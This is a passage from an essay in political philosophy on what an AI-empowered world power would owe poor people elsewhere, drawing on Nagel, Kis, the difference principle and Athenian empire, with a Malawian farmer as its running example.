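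A world ruler might take that power away without obviously oppressing anyone. *The 'Algorithmic Leviathan' in Global Space*, a paper for a conference in January 2027, argues that automated systems can remove the occasions for political argument by satisfying each person's preferences directly. The farmer's phone might offer her exactly the loan she wanted, and the other farmers in her valley might be just as pleased with theirs. But if the loans all favour tobacco, the valley will soon grow little else, without its people ever meeting to decide whether they want that. The paper proposes a Global Algorithmic Oversight Board and democratic participation across borders. Such a board could help while power was still divided, but once a ruler could block any threat to its supremacy, the board would have only the powers the ruler let it keep.

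A more promising answer is never to put all the power in one place. Nagel cites a design by the philosopher Janos Kis, in which states keep the main responsibility for governing justly but share their sovereignty with global bodies that each have one function, such as trade, the environment or human rights. One such body might inspect the largest data centres but have no power over police or taxes. This would avoid much of what Kant feared. But it would leave Malawi mainly responsible for the farmer's income unless one of the bodies could redistribute money between countries, and rich countries would be reluctant to create such a body.

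### Who would owe the farmer her share?

If the AI state governs the world and owes each Malawian another 27 units a year, somebody has to give up the money. Nagel thinks people owe justice to one another through the institutions they share. A teacher in the AI state would not have to send the farmer part of her salary, just as she does not now have to work out what she owes each poor citizen of her own country. Her duty is to support fair taxes and pay them. The government has to act, because only it can tax everyone.

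The tax would fall unequally on the hegemon's citizens. Suppose 1 percent of them own all its AI and the teacher owns none. The difference principle applies to people according to how well off they are, whatever their nationality, so most of the money should come from the owners. A citizen who had lost her job to AI might receive money under the same rule as the farmer. Treating the transfer as a payment from one nation to another overlooks the possibility that most of the gains belong to very few people.

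People can owe something without being to blame for it. If your father steals a painting and hangs it in your bedroom, you have done nothing wrong, but you still have to give it back. Similarly, the subjects of a dictator who enriches them at other people's expense may have to give up the advantage even if they could not have prevented the conquest. Miklosi's reconstruction of Nagel, on which citizens share their state's responsibility, may therefore be less harsh than it seems when the state is a dictatorship that claimed to act for people who never supported it.

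In a democracy, citizens bear more of the blame because they could have voted for something else. Those who opposed the policy are less to blame than those who supported it, but both groups have to pay the tax. The farmer's claim is the same either way. Athens in the fifth century BC was a democracy, but the cities that paid it tribute had no vote in its assembly and no say in how it spent the money. Thucydides has the Athenian leader Pericles tell his fellow citizens that their empire was like a tyranny.

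Some people hope that democracies will use a lead in AI to spread democracy. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggesting that a coalition of democracies could share the benefits of AI with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". This might be good for Malawians if it helped them remove a dictator, but as a way of distributing income, it treats their share as a reward for support. A supplier may perhaps make such an offer, but a government may not make its subjects' fair shares depend on their loyalty. If the coalition came to govern Malawi, it would owe Malawians their fair shares even if they voted for its opponents.

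A democratic hegemon that followed its own principles would also have to let its subjects vote. In the earlier example, its citizens are 5 percent of the world's population, so everyone else would outnumber them nineteen to one, and the citizens could lose control of the tax system, the army and the AI. Few electorates would accept that, so even a democracy would have a strong reason to leave foreign governments in place and insist that it rules only its own citizens.
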